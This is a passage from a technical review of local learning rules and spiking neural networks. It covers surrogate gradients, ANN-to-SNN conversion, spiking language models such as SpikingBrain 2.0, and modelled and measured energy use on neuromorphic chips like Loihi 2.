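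These results come from networks whose memory lies in the slow responses of individual neurons. The 2024 version of the paper left spiking networks and networks with loops between neurons to later work. E-prop has therefore succeeded in recurrent networks with few layers, while GLE has succeeded in deeper networks without loops. GLE's error pathway also needs weights that mirror the forward ones, which the Bern group hopes to get with local alignment rules like the one based on spike timing. In the larger simulations, the researchers kept the errors from influencing the forward activity, because the networks had become sensitive to how strong this influence was.

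In *A Variational Latent Equilibrium for Learning in Neuronal Circuits*, Brandt, Haider and colleagues (2026) give the theory a firmer basis. They derive the exact continuous-time equivalent of backpropagation through time from an energy function, then modify it to make it local. According to EBRAINS's *From brains to AI*, the Bern group is now looking for signs of these mechanisms in brain data and designing circuits that would use them.

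### Online learning in state-space models

Some recent recurrent networks avoid most of the computation and memory that real-time recurrent learning normally requires. In many *state-space models*, which process long sequences using simple linear memories, each unit's state depends only on its own past and the current input. The sum over other neurons then disappears from the equation for Pₖ, and one trace per weight gives the exact gradient for that layer. *Online Fine-Tuning of Carbon Emission Predictions using Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2025) uses this property to update a forecasting model after every new input.

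Stacking layers brings back some of the difficulty, because a weight in a lower layer can also affect the output through the memory of the layers above. An exact trace would have to account for that influence too. Many researchers still accept the approximation. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) uses RFLO for all online updates in networks meant to recover when their input distribution changes. In hardware, *Rapid learning with phase-change memory-based in-memory computing through learning-to-learn* applies a variant of e-prop to robot-arm movements.

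The networks in this work are all far smaller than large language models, which have billions of weights. The GLE network for spoken commands has about 1.2 million. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes a practical online method whose computational requirements do not grow with the length of the sequence as a potential "major breakthrough". E-prop already keeps its requirements per step fixed, but only by leaving out part of the gradient.

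Learning how a network's memories fade may not always be worthwhile. In *When Learning Hurts*, Morgan and Khan (2026) compared networks that learn this with *echo state networks*, which keep their recurrent connections fixed and train only the output. When data were scarce and learning had to happen in real time, the fixed networks performed better and took less computation to train. A device that must adapt from a few examples may therefore do best without credit assignment through time.

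## Accuracy of spiking networks, from image recognition to language models

Most of the networks that Bellec and colleagues trained with e-prop were *spiking networks*, whose units keep an internal voltage and communicate by spikes. Their learning rule was unusual for this field, because researchers train nearly all accurate spiking networks by backpropagation, either directly or by training an ordinary network and then converting it into a spiking one. The units in those networks compute somewhat like neurons, but the learning is not brain-like. A high score from such a network is therefore evidence that spikes can carry enough information for a hard task, but little evidence that local rules can learn.

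### A neuron that leaks and fires

The standard unit is the *leaky integrate-and-fire neuron*. Its voltage leaks away over time while its inputs add to it. When the voltage reaches a threshold θ, the neuron fires and the voltage drops. In discrete time steps,

u(t) = β r(t−1) + I(t)

s(t) = 1 if u(t) ≥ θ, otherwise 0

r(t) = u(t) − θ s(t)

where I is the input, β the fraction of the voltage that survives from one step to the next, u the voltage before any spike, s the spike, and r the voltage left afterwards.

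Suppose β is 0.5, the threshold is 1, and a single input neuron fires at every step through a weight of 0.6:

| Step | Voltage before firing | Spike | Voltage left |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 1.050 | 1 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.913 | 0 | 0.913 |
| 6 | 1.056 | 1 | 0.056 |

At step 3, half of the 0.9 remains and the input adds 0.6, which takes the voltage past the threshold. The neuron then fires every third step.

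A *soft reset* subtracts the threshold from the voltage after a spike. A *hard reset* sets the voltage to a fixed value, usually zero, and discards whatever exceeded the threshold. *Parallel Training in Spiking Neural Networks* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a neuron that has no leak, a threshold of 1 and a single input of 4. The neuron fires once with a hard reset and at four steps in a row with a soft reset.

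### Surrogate gradients

In the example above, every weight from 0.58 to 0.64 produces the same two spikes, so the derivative of the spike count is zero in that range and gradient descent cannot adjust the weight.

A *surrogate gradient* keeps the all-or-nothing spike in the forward pass and replaces only its derivative in the backward pass. One common replacement is a triangle centred on the threshold:

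g(u) = max(0, α(1 − α|u − θ|))

Increasing the constant α makes the triangle taller and narrower. The triangle is highest at the threshold, so learning most affects neurons that only just fired or only just failed to.

Suppose the neuron should fire three times in six steps instead of twice, and the loss is half the squared difference, so the error is −1. Backpropagation through time also needs the weight's influence on the voltage at each step. If we treat the resets as fixed, this influence halves at every step and then grows by 1, because the input neuron has fired again. With α = 1, the calculation is:

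| Step | Surrogate slope | Influence of the weight | Product |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 1.500 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 1.750 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 1.875 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.913 | 1.938 | 1.77 |
| 6 | 0.944 | 1.969 | 1.86 |

The products add up to 8.41, and multiplying by the error gives a gradient of −8.41. With a step size of 0.01, the weight rises from 0.6 to 0.684. The neuron now fires at steps 2, 4 and 6, matching the target.

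Accuracy depends on the shape of the surrogate gradient. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Direct Training for Spiking Neural Networks with Circulate-Firing Neurons*, trained a spiking ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With a triangular surrogate, accuracy was 89.3% at α = 0.5, 95.2% at α = 2 and 85.6% at α = 5. With a rectangular one, it was 94.8% at a width of 1 and 36.9% at a width of 5. They let the network learn α for each layer and time step. *Stabilizing Direct Training of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes a surrogate that is less sensitive to the threshold and a better choice of starting voltages. Together, these changes raised the ImageNet accuracy of two spiking transformers by 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points.

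Surrogate gradients remove only one of the biological objections to backpropagation, the missing derivative of a spike. Errors still travel back through copies of the forward weights, and the computer still has to store and replay every time step.

### Converting a trained network

The other main route is conversion. As *NeuroTrain* (2026), a survey of local learning rules for spiking networks, explains, engineers train an ordinary network by backpropagation and then transfer its weights to a spiking network of the same design. All the learning therefore takes place without spikes.

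This works because a neuron's firing rate can represent an ordinary unit's output. For example, a neuron with no leak, a soft reset, a threshold of 1 and a constant input of 0.3 fires at steps 4, 7 and 10. That is three times in ten steps, so its rate is 0.3. A negative input never makes it fire, and an input above 1 makes it fire at every step. Its rate therefore follows the *ReLU*, a standard activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, except that the rate cannot exceed 1.

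Conversion loses precision when the spiking network runs for only a few steps. In four steps, the same neuron fires once, giving a rate of 0.25 instead of 0.3, because the only possible rates are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. These errors add up over the layers. One early conversion in Zhou and colleagues' comparison took 2,048 steps to reach 93.6% on CIFAR-10. A later method, QCFS, trains the ordinary network with an activation function already limited to a few levels, so conversion introduces less error. It reached 95.7% with 32 steps, on a slightly deeper network.

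Transformers are harder to convert because some of their operations have no natural equivalent in spikes. These include multiplying one set of activations by another and rescaling a layer by its own average and spread. Some conversions therefore leave parts of the network unconverted. *A New Perspective on ANN-to-SNN Conversion* (2026) keeps the queries, one of the three sets of numbers that attention combines, in floating point by default.

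Oh and Lee (2026), in *Spiking Neural Networks Incrementally Track Firing-Rate Networks*, study spiking networks whose input keeps changing, as in video. They prove that a network of leaky neurons always moves towards the output the ordinary network would give for the current input, closing a fixed fraction of the gap at each step. It never settles exactly, but the error stays bounded if the input changes slowly. Neurons without a leak match the ordinary network exactly once the input is constant. However, they average over their whole history, so after a thousand steps a new input hardly changes their output. Earlier conversions avoided this by resetting the network at every frame. The leaky network keeps its voltages from one frame to the next and needs only a few steps per frame when successive frames are similar.

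### ImageNet scores

Directly trained spiking networks have improved quickly on ImageNet. *Adaptive Spiking Neurons for Vision and Language Modeling* (2026) reports 74.8% for Spikformer, an early spiking transformer, with four time steps, and above 80% for later designs. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) reports that a version of QKFormer has passed 85% with four steps. For converted networks, *Reducing ANN-SNN Conversion Error via Residual Membrane Potential Alignment* (2026) reports 78.1% for the transformer ViT-B/16 with six steps. An earlier method scored about 0.6 points higher but needed 32 steps.

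The table compares some of these results with those of ordinary networks of similar size. The scores for the ordinary networks come from pretrained models distributed with PyTorch, a widely used programming library. Accuracies are in percent, and sizes are in millions of weights.

| Spiking network | Training | Time steps | Accuracy | Ordinary network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| SEW ResNet-18 | Direct | 4* | 68.2 | ResNet-18 | 69.8 |
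| SAFformer (27) | Direct | 4* | 80.4 | Swin-T (28) | 81.5 |
| QKFormer (65) | Direct | 4 | above 85 | EfficientNetV2-M (54) | 85.1 |
| VGG-16 | Converted | 16 | 56.5 | VGG-16 | 71.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | Converted | 6 | 78.1 | ViT-B/16 | 81.1 |

The directly trained networks come within about two points of ordinary ones. The comparison is rough because the training recipes and image sizes differ, and the PyTorch models are not the ones the researchers converted. Converting a better ordinary network can also produce a better spiking one. But VGG-16's loss of 15 points is too large for differences in training recipes to explain, and that network needs more than 16 steps.

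The asterisks mark *virtual* time steps. For both the SEW ResNet-18 result (Huang and colleagues) and the SAFformer result (*SAFformer*, 2026), the network ran for a single step during training. Each neuron sent a whole number from 0 to 4, which a neuromorphic chip could later replace with that many separate spikes. A network trained this way is close to an ordinary network with activities rounded to five levels. This method takes less computation to train and improves accuracy, but the voltage no longer builds up over time, which was much of what made the neuron brain-like.

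Other results suggest that a single yes-or-no spike carries too little information. In *BSViT* (2026), neurons can fire bursts, as real neurons do. Increasing the number of burst levels from one to 20 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.7% to 95.8%. Zhou and colleagues' neurons send whole numbers from −2 to 2, although real neurons cannot send negative spikes. Their spiking ResNet-18 scored 97.3% on CIFAR-10 with four time steps, slightly better than the 96.7% scored by an ordinary ResNet-18 with the same number of weights.

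### Learning from the timing of spikes

Networks that learn by local spike rules do far worse. The best-known of these rules is *spike-timing-dependent plasticity* (STDP), which biologists have observed at many real synapses. In its usual form, a synapse strengthens if its sending neuron fires just before its receiving neuron and weakens if the order is reversed:

Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ) if Δt > 0,  Δw = −A₋ e^(−|Δt|/τ) if Δt < 0

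Here Δt is the time from the sending neuron's spike to the receiving neuron's, τ is typically tens of milliseconds, and A₊ and A₋ set the size of the changes. If τ is 20 milliseconds, a pair of spikes 5 milliseconds apart has 78% of the maximum effect and a pair 40 milliseconds apart has 14%.

STDP strengthens inputs that help to predict a neuron's firing, whether or not the firing is useful. Like Hebb's rule, it has no error signal. *Reward-modulated* STDP multiplies each weight change by a reward. Every synapse receives the same reward, which brings back the problem of learning from a single number. Zhou and colleagues describe STDP methods as largely confined to shallow networks.

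In *Biologically Plausible Learning via Bidirectional Spike-Based Distillation*, presented at ICLR, Wang, Zhangyanxun and colleagues (2026) tried to give each neuron its own teaching signal while still using spikes. They train two spiking networks together. The forward network turns an image into a label, and the backward network is trained to reconstruct the image from the correct label. The networks have separate weights, and each layer has as many neurons from one as from the other.

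Learning pushes the two networks to agree, one layer at a time. For a batch of images, let Cₖⱼ be the cosine similarity between the voltages that image k produces in a layer of the forward network and the voltages that the label of image j produces in the same layer of the backward one. The layer's loss is

Σₖ (1 − Cₖₖ)² + λ Σₖ Σⱼ≠ₖ max(0, Cₖⱼ)²

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term draws an image and its own label together, and the second pushes an image away from the labels of other images. If an image has a similarity of 0.6 to its own label and 0.3 to another, these contribute 0.16 and 0.09λ. The second term is essential, because without it the two networks could agree by giving every image the same response. When Wang and colleagues used a plain squared difference instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 16.9%.

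No error crosses from one layer to the next. Since the loss compares voltages and stops at the layer's own incoming weights, the update also never has to differentiate a spike. These are the test accuracies in percent for convolutional networks:

| Training method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Backpropagation, ordinary network | 99.56 | 94.36 | 87.12 | 57.75 |
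| Backpropagation, spiking network | 99.25 | 94.13 | 87.02 | 57.21 |
| Spike-based distillation | 99.44 | 90.81 | 84.13 | 53.48 |
| Reward-modulated STDP | 91.67 | 50.02 | 33.19 | 1.49 |

Reward-modulated STDP learns handwritten digits fairly well but is barely above chance with 100 classes. Spike-based distillation is three to four points less accurate than backpropagation on the harder images, and the two backpropagation rows show that using spikes barely reduces accuracy here. At predicting the next character of the Harry Potter books, distillation scored 41.8%, well above the 27.8% of a spiking network trained by backpropagation but ten points below an ordinary network.

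Wang and colleagues call these results comparable to backpropagation, which is fair for small image tests. They also tested the method on Tiny ImageNet, but its accuracy on full ImageNet, where other local methods have struggled, is not yet known. Much of its lead over Lv and colleagues' dendritic method on CIFAR-10, 84.1% to 70.9%, may come from a better network or training recipe. The dendritic score is identical to the one in Lv and colleagues' own paper, where backpropagation scored only 75.1%, compared with 87.1% in Wang and colleagues' tests.

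The rule is also not fully local. Computing the similarity requires the voltages of the whole layer and the responses to other images in the batch, which are not physically present at the synapse. The method is still a real advance in biological plausibility because it avoids weight transport and sending errors backward between layers, but a biological circuit would need some further mechanism to compute the similarity.

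### SpikingBrain 2.0

*SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, April 2026) describes the most prominent spiking language model, which has 5 billion parameters and was never trained to use spikes. The team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences built it from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an existing 4-billion-parameter transformer, and kept most of that transformer's weights.

The biggest change to the model is in how it handles attention, which is unrelated to spikes. Full attention compares every word with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long texts, so Pan and colleagues kept it in only one of the model's 36 layers. In nine others the model compares each word with selected blocks of earlier text, and in the remaining 26 it mainly uses a compressed running summary. They chose the nine by replacing attention in one layer at a time and measuring which replacements hurt performance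 most.

The altered model at first predicted text very badly, so Pan and colleagues retrained it to imitate the outputs and internal activities of the original Qwen, a method called *distillation*. They used about 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for this and another 11 billion to restore its ability to handle long texts. They then trained it on example answers and worked reasoning. The process took about 4,700 hours of A100 GPU time and used backpropagation at every stage.

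The model uses spikes only when it runs after training. It rounds the numbers that enter its large weight matrices to 8-bit integers, then writes each one as a sign and seven binary digits. For example, 37 is 32 + 4 + 1, or 0100101 in binary, which becomes three spikes in seven time steps. The receiving circuit multiplies each spike by the value of its time step, so a spike in the step for 32 counts eight times as much as one in the step for 4. About 36% of the time steps contain a spike. This method has no leaking voltage, and the spikes encode the rounded integers exactly, so any loss of accuracy comes from the rounding.

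That loss is small. On eight mostly multiple-choice tests, Qwen3-4B averaged 65.9%, SpikingBrain with ordinary numbers 63.9%, and the version rounded for spikes 63.5%. Qwen3-4B's lead is wider on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the scores were 68.3%, 62.4% and 62.2%. On both measures, changing the architecture lowered the score much more than the spikes did.

After further training, Pan and colleagues compared SpikingBrain with its source model on harder tasks, this time without the rounding:

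| Test | Qwen3-4B | SpikingBrain 2.0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 72.5 | 69.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.0 | 68.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.2 | 81.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 72.3 | 52.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| LongBench (long documents) | 40.0 | 37.0 |

The conversion preserved knowledge better than reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, a reasoning version of SpikingBrain scored 33.3%, compared with 76.7% for Qwen's own reasoning model. Further distillation from Qwen's model raised SpikingBrain's score to 46.7%. Pan and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps mainly to limited training data. They may be right, but these tests do not separate the effect of the data from that of the new attention layers.

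SpikingBrain is therefore good evidence that a language model can run on a spike code with little loss, though it doesn't show whether a model can learn with spikes. Pan and colleagues deliberately avoided conventional spiking neurons, which they argue are poorly suited to large-scale training because their state must be computed step by step and an all-or-nothing signal is too imprecise for stable learning.

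### Training all the time steps at once

Huang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on SpikingBrain, trace the first of these problems to the reset. Without it, the voltage of a leaky neuron is just a weighted sum of past inputs,

u(t) = I(t) + β I(t−1) + β² I(t−2) + …

and a GPU can compute it for every time step at once. With a reset, the voltage at each step depends on whether the neuron fired at the step before, so the steps have to wait their turn. In a sequence of thousands of steps, most of the GPU stands idle.

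The reset cannot simply go, because it also keeps the voltage under control. A neuron with no reset and a slow leak would keep firing in response to a weak but steady input. Huang and colleagues replace both the reset and the fixed leak with a leak that depends on the last few inputs:

u(t) = a(t) u(t−1) + (1 − a(t)) I(t)

A small learned filter computes a(t), which lies between 0 and 1. When a(t) is close to 0, the neuron keeps almost none of its past state, much as it would after a hard reset. But a(t) depends only on the inputs, not on the neuron's own spikes, so the GPU can still compute all the steps together. Once trained, the network can run one step at a time.

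On sequences of 16,000 steps, this neuron trained 25.6 times faster than the best-known earlier parallel design. It was also more accurate. A network of these neurons scored 90.1% on CIFAR-10 images presented one column at a time, compared with 81.5% for standard leaky neurons. Part of the gain came from letting neurons send whole numbers up to 4, because the new neuron scored 87.5% at best with single spikes.

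The language result is more modest. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, a 75-million-parameter network reached a *perplexity* of 28.5. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Two earlier spiking models scored 32.3 and 39.8. *LongSpike* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the usual leaky neuron but trains a small network to predict the neuron's entire spike train at once. It also adds a memory that fades more slowly than exponentially, which helps with long sequences.

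These methods make spiking networks faster to train by making their units less like biological neurons. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their neuron is not yet ready for neuromorphic chips, because calculating the leak takes multiplications and other operations that a simple spiking neuron does not need.

### One spike per neuron

In *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron*, published in September 2026, Zhao, Omidi and colleagues instead trained a spiking language model from scratch. Their largest model has 1.5 billion parameters, the same as the largest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

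Each neuron fires at most once in a fixed window of time, and the timing of the spike represents a number, with earlier spikes representing larger values. To represent negative numbers, Zhao and colleagues measure time from the middle of the window. In a 10-millisecond window, a spike at 2 milliseconds represents +3 and a spike at 9 milliseconds represents −4.

Each incoming spike switches on a current that is proportional to its weight and flows until the window ends. An earlier spike therefore adds more charge, and the total is a weighted sum of the inputs. In the next window, the receiving neuron's voltage rises at a steady rate, so a neuron that has collected more charge reaches its threshold sooner. With weights of 0.5 and 0.25, the two spikes above add up to 0.5 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 0.5, and a suitably adjusted neuron fires half a millisecond before the middle of its own window. Using spike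 timing can also avoid the problem of the missing derivative, because a slightly stronger input makes the spike arrive slightly earlier.

A few operations in a transformer do not fit this scheme exactly. Rescaling a layer requires dividing by a square root, which Zhao and colleagues approximate with two small layers that they train beforehand and then freeze. The softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, works on the voltages instead of spikes.

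The table compares two sizes of the model with the ordinary GPT-2. LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, which usually depends on something much earlier in the text.

| Model | Common-sense tests (%) | LAMBADA accuracy (%) | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2, small | 40.7 | 32.6 | 37.4 |
| One-spike model, small | 42.5 | 25.4 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 51.6 | 51.2 | 20.4 |
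| One-spike model, 1.5 billion | 49.5 | 39.4 | 26.6 |

The common-sense scores are close, but the one-spike model is clearly worse at predicting text. Zhao and colleagues suggest that small rounding errors in the spike times build up over a long passage before the decisive word. Common-sense questions have short answers that differ clearly in likelihood, so the same errors seldom change which answer ranks highest.

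The close common-sense scores may well understate how much accuracy is lost by using spikes. Zhao and colleagues trained the spiking model on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for their educational value, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a less selective set of pages. The one-spike model's biggest gains over GPT-2 are on ARC, a set of school science questions, where educational text would help most. Comparing the spiking model with an ordinary GPT-2 trained on the same text would give a better measure of the loss.

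## Energy use of spiking networks on real chips

The main practical argument for spiking networks is that one slightly less accurate than an ordinary network could still be worth using if it needed much less energy. Most papers support this argument without running anything on a chip. They count operations and multiply by a fixed amount of energy for each, and the estimate depends heavily on which uses of energy they include.

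### The usual estimate

An ordinary network does one multiplication and one addition for every connection. A spike has no size to multiply by, so a spiking network only adds the connection's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, once per spike. The commonly quoted energy figures are 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a multiplication with an addition and 0.9 picojoules for an addition alone. *Learning Neuron Dynamics within Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) specifies that these figures are for 32-bit floating-point numbers on chips made with 45-nanometre technology, which is now very old.

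If the network runs for T time steps and each neuron fires in a fraction r of them, the ratio of the two energies is

E(spiking) / E(ordinary) = 0.9 T r / 4.6

With four time steps and a firing rate of 20%, each connection carries 0.8 spikes on average and uses 0.72 picojoules, 6.4 times less than in the non-spiking network. The two networks use equal energy when the average number of spikes per connection, T r, reaches 5.1. A neuron that sends single spikes can fire at most once per step, so with five steps or fewer the spiking network uses less energy even if every neuron fires at every step. With 32 steps, it uses less energy only if the firing rate is below 16%.

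Other papers assume different energies per operation. Zhou and colleagues, whose spiking ResNet-18 slightly outperformed an ordinary one on CIFAR-10, assume 0.077 picojoules for a spiking operation and 12.5 picojoules for an ordinary one, a ratio of about 160. They report 0.468 millijoules for the spiking network with four time steps and 7 millijoules for the ordinary one, a 15-fold saving. But the spiking network performs 6.08 billion operations, while 7 millijoules at 12.5 picojoules per operation corresponds to only 0.56 billion for the ordinary one. At 0.9 picojoules per spiking operation and 4.6 per ordinary one, the totals would be 5.5 and 2.6 millijoules, so the spiking network would use about twice as much energy.

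The operation counts are also suspicious. Neurons that send whole numbers from −2 to 2 can cause at most eight additions per connection in four steps, yet the counts differ by a factor of eleven. A multiplication and an addition together may count as two operations in one total and as one in the other. Correcting for that would make the two networks roughly equal, so there would still be no saving.

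### What the estimate leaves out

A chip has to fetch a weight from memory before it can add it. *An Analytical Estimation of Spiking Neural Networks Energy Efficiency* (2022) assumes that one access uses 10 picojoules for an 8-kilobyte memory and 100 picojoules for a one-megabyte memory. Even the smaller figure is more than twice the energy of the multiplication that spikes avoid. An ordinary network can fetch each weight once per input, whereas a spiking network may have to fetch the same weight again at every time step. *All in one timestep* (2025) cites an estimate that additions at the synapses account for only 1% of the energy used by a spiking VGG-16.

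The chip also has to update voltages. A leaky neuron's voltage changes at every step even when no spike arrives, so the chip reads it, changes it and writes it back. *SpikeBill* (2026), a simulator for estimating the costs of neuromorphic chips, uses a figure of about 51 picojoules per neuron per step for Intel's first Loihi chip, whether or not the neuron spikes. Over four steps, that adds about 0.2 picojoules per connection for a neuron with a thousand inputs and about 20 for a neuron with ten.

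Finally, the chip has to move spikes between neurons. Each spike carries one bit, but the chip sends it as a message with an address, which has to be routed and may have to wait its turn. *SpikeBill* assigns 24 to 34 picojoules to each synaptic event on Loihi, about 27 to 37 times the usual 0.9. Comparing this with 4.6 picojoules for an ordinary network would be unfair, because the 4.6 figure, like the 0.9, leaves out memory. *STEP* (2025) counted memory accesses for both kinds of network and found that a spiking transformer used slightly less energy on arithmetic but more overall than an ordinary transformer with low-precision numbers.

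### Comparing equals

The choice of ordinary network to compare against matters as much as the constants. *Sustainable AI* (2025) argues for using an optimised network that keeps data close to the arithmetic circuits, reuses it and skips multiplications by zero.

In *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared each spiking network with an ordinary "twin" that has the same structure and weight precision. A spiking neuron that can fire up to T times in T time steps can represent T + 1 values, so the matching neuron in the twin sends a number with just enough bits to encode that many values. With five time steps, that is three bits. The researchers modelled the energy used for arithmetic, weight fetches, voltage updates and signal movement, assuming that 80% of the ordinary network's activations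 are zero.

Under typical conditions for a neuromorphic chip, the spiking network uses less energy than its non-spiking twin only if its firing rate is below 10.4% with two time steps, or 5.7% with five. By the usual estimate, it uses less energy at any firing rate in both cases. Most of the difference between the estimates comes from the energy needed to move signals. In the model, sending a spike to a neighbouring core takes 3 picojoules, while sending one bit of an ordinary signal in a steady stream takes 0.25. The twin's three bits therefore take 0.75 picojoules. Five time steps at a firing rate r take 5 × 3 × r picojoules, which equals 0.75 when r is 5%. Other energy uses raise the threshold slightly, to 5.7%.

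Yan and colleagues then measured firing rates in trained networks and put them into the model. The last column of the table gives the spiking network's energy divided by its twin's, so a number above 1 means that the spiking network uses more energy. In the SST-2 test, a network classifies sentences as positive or negative.

| Network and task | Time steps | Firing rate (%) | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Spiking accuracy (%) | Energy ratio |
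|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 5.5 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 0.99 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 7.1 | 92.2 | 91.8 | 1.41 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 5.9 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 1.07 |
| RepVGG, ImageNet | 10 | 12.4 | 78.3 | 78.2 | 2.23 |
| Transformer, SST-2 | 3 | 34.0 | 90.1 | 89.9 | 1.50 |
| Transformer, SST-2 | 15 | 30.4 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 3.76 |

The transformers do worst because their neurons fire often. Above a firing rate of roughly 12 to 17%, sending every zero and one in a steady stream takes less energy than sending spikes as separate messages. The energy ratio then depends mainly on the number of time steps divided by the number of bits. Fifteen steps divided by four bits gives 3.75, close to the ratio of 3.79 for a spiking version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

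These are modelled energies, and the exact threshold depends on the hardware. Changing the model's energy values by half, one at a time, moved the 5.7% figure to between 3.4 and 10.8%. With the standard values, spiking networks used less energy in one of 12 VGG-16 tests, but when sending a spike took no more energy than sending an ordinary bit, they used 13 to 41% less in all 12. Cheaper spike transport may explain the favourable result in *Spike-Aware Gradient-Based Mixed-Precision Quantization of Spiking Neural Networks for Vision Applications* (2026), which simulated two specialised designs, one for each kind of network. On LoAS, a design that Yan and colleagues credit with reducing the energy needed to move spikes, spiking networks used 2.6 to 2.7 times less energy with 16 time steps and 4.3 to 4.5 times less with four.

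Sending fewer spikes also saves energy. Yan and colleagues tested networks in which each active neuron fired once and encoded its value in the spike's timing. These networks used less energy than ordinary ones in five of six CIFAR-10 tests and two of six CIFAR-100 tests. Zhao and colleagues use this kind of code in their language models. In their version of BERT, an earlier language model, neurons send 0.8 spikes on average, compared with 1.2 and 3.2 in two other spiking versions. Zhao and colleagues call it "imprudent" to compare spiking and ordinary networks by counting only additions and multiplications. They do not claim a saving over ordinary networks, because their own count leaves out memory, communication and the circuits that time the spikes.

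### Energy per unit of capacity

In *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs, RNNs, and SNNs*, Kranzlmüller, Esser and Kutyniok (2026) object that two networks of the same size may differ in the range of functions they can represent. They measure this *expressivity* by the number of regions a network can divide its possible inputs into, where the network's response is simple within each region. With w neurons per layer, this number is at most 2^(Lw) for an ordinary network with L hidden layers and 2^(Tw) for a spiking network that runs for T steps. Because extra layers do not raise the spiking bound, the researchers give the spiking network a single hidden layer. They then divide each network's energy by the exponent in its bound.

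One energy model assumes that a multiplication uses as much energy as four additions, and a memory access as much as five. An ordinary operation needs one multiplication, one addition and four memory accesses, which together use as much energy as 25 additions. A spiking operation needs one addition and three memory accesses, equivalent to 16 additions. Counting memory therefore reduces the spiking network's advantage per operation from 5.1 times to 1.6. With four time steps, and ignoring voltage updates, the two networks would use equal energy at a firing rate of 39%.

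Dividing energy by expressivity makes the comparison more favourable to spiking networks. One example in the paper has 100 time steps, one input value per step, 50 outputs, ten neurons per layer and five hidden layers in the ordinary network. If half the spiking neurons fire at each step, the paper's formulas give the spiking network almost 13 times the energy use of the ordinary one. But its expressivity exponent is 1,000, compared with 50, so it counts as more efficient, and would do so up to a firing rate of about 95%.

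This is a weak reason to choose a spiking network. The extra capacity helps only if the task needs it and training can achieve it, but the user pays for the energy either way. Kranzlmüller and colleagues also counted the regions in small random networks and found that the number grew considerably faster with width in ordinary networks than in spiking ones, although the upper bounds were equal. Their model also assumes that the ordinary network carries out every multiplication by zero. The analysis is a useful warning that networks of equal size can differ in ability, but Yan and colleagues' method of matching precision and checking accuracy is a better guide to the energy needed for a given task.

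Large savings can also come from changing the architecture. *SpikySpace* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that its spiking forecaster uses 78.9 times less energy than an ordinary transformer and 26.6 times less than a spiking transformer, so the two transformers differ by only a factor of three. Most of the saving seems to come from replacing attention with a state-space model, which would also be possible in an ordinary network. *Frequency Matching in Spiking Neural Networks for mmWave Sensing* (2026) studies radar signals. Its spiking version of the old image network LeNet used 99 to 173 times less energy than the original, depending on the dataset, but only three to five times less than the most efficient ordinary network tested. The energy figures for both ordinary networks are the operation count times 4.6 picojoules, so they too were calculated rather than measured.

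### Tests on Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker 2

Loihi 2, Intel's current neuromorphic research chip, has 120 neuron cores, each with its own memory. The cores share a common time step but exchange messages only when there is something to send. The baseline in many comparisons is the Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices.

The best-documented language test uses a model that is not a spiking network. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a 370-million-parameter model that has a running memory instead of attention. Its weights take only three values, so additions replace its large matrix multiplications. The researchers compared the model on Loihi 2 with two transformers on a Jetson and with the same model on an H100, a data-centre GPU, processing one text at a time in every case. The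 table gives the energy per token in millijoules for texts of 500 and 16,000 tokens. "Reading" means processing a prompt, when the model can work on many tokens at once.

| Model and hardware | Writing, 500 | Writing, 16,000 | Reading, 500 | Reading, 16,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 370M model, Loihi 2 | 405 | 405 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Same model, H100 | 10,100 | 9,800 | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama-style, 400M, Jetson | 723 | 1,200 | 11.7 | 11.5 |
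| Qwen, 500M, Jetson | 791 | 1,200 | 17.9 | 5.3 |

Loihi 2 uses about 1/25 as much energy as the H100 to generate text, but four times as much to read a long prompt. Generating a single text one token at a time leaves most of a large GPU idle. A company serving many users would process their requests together, a case the table does not cover.

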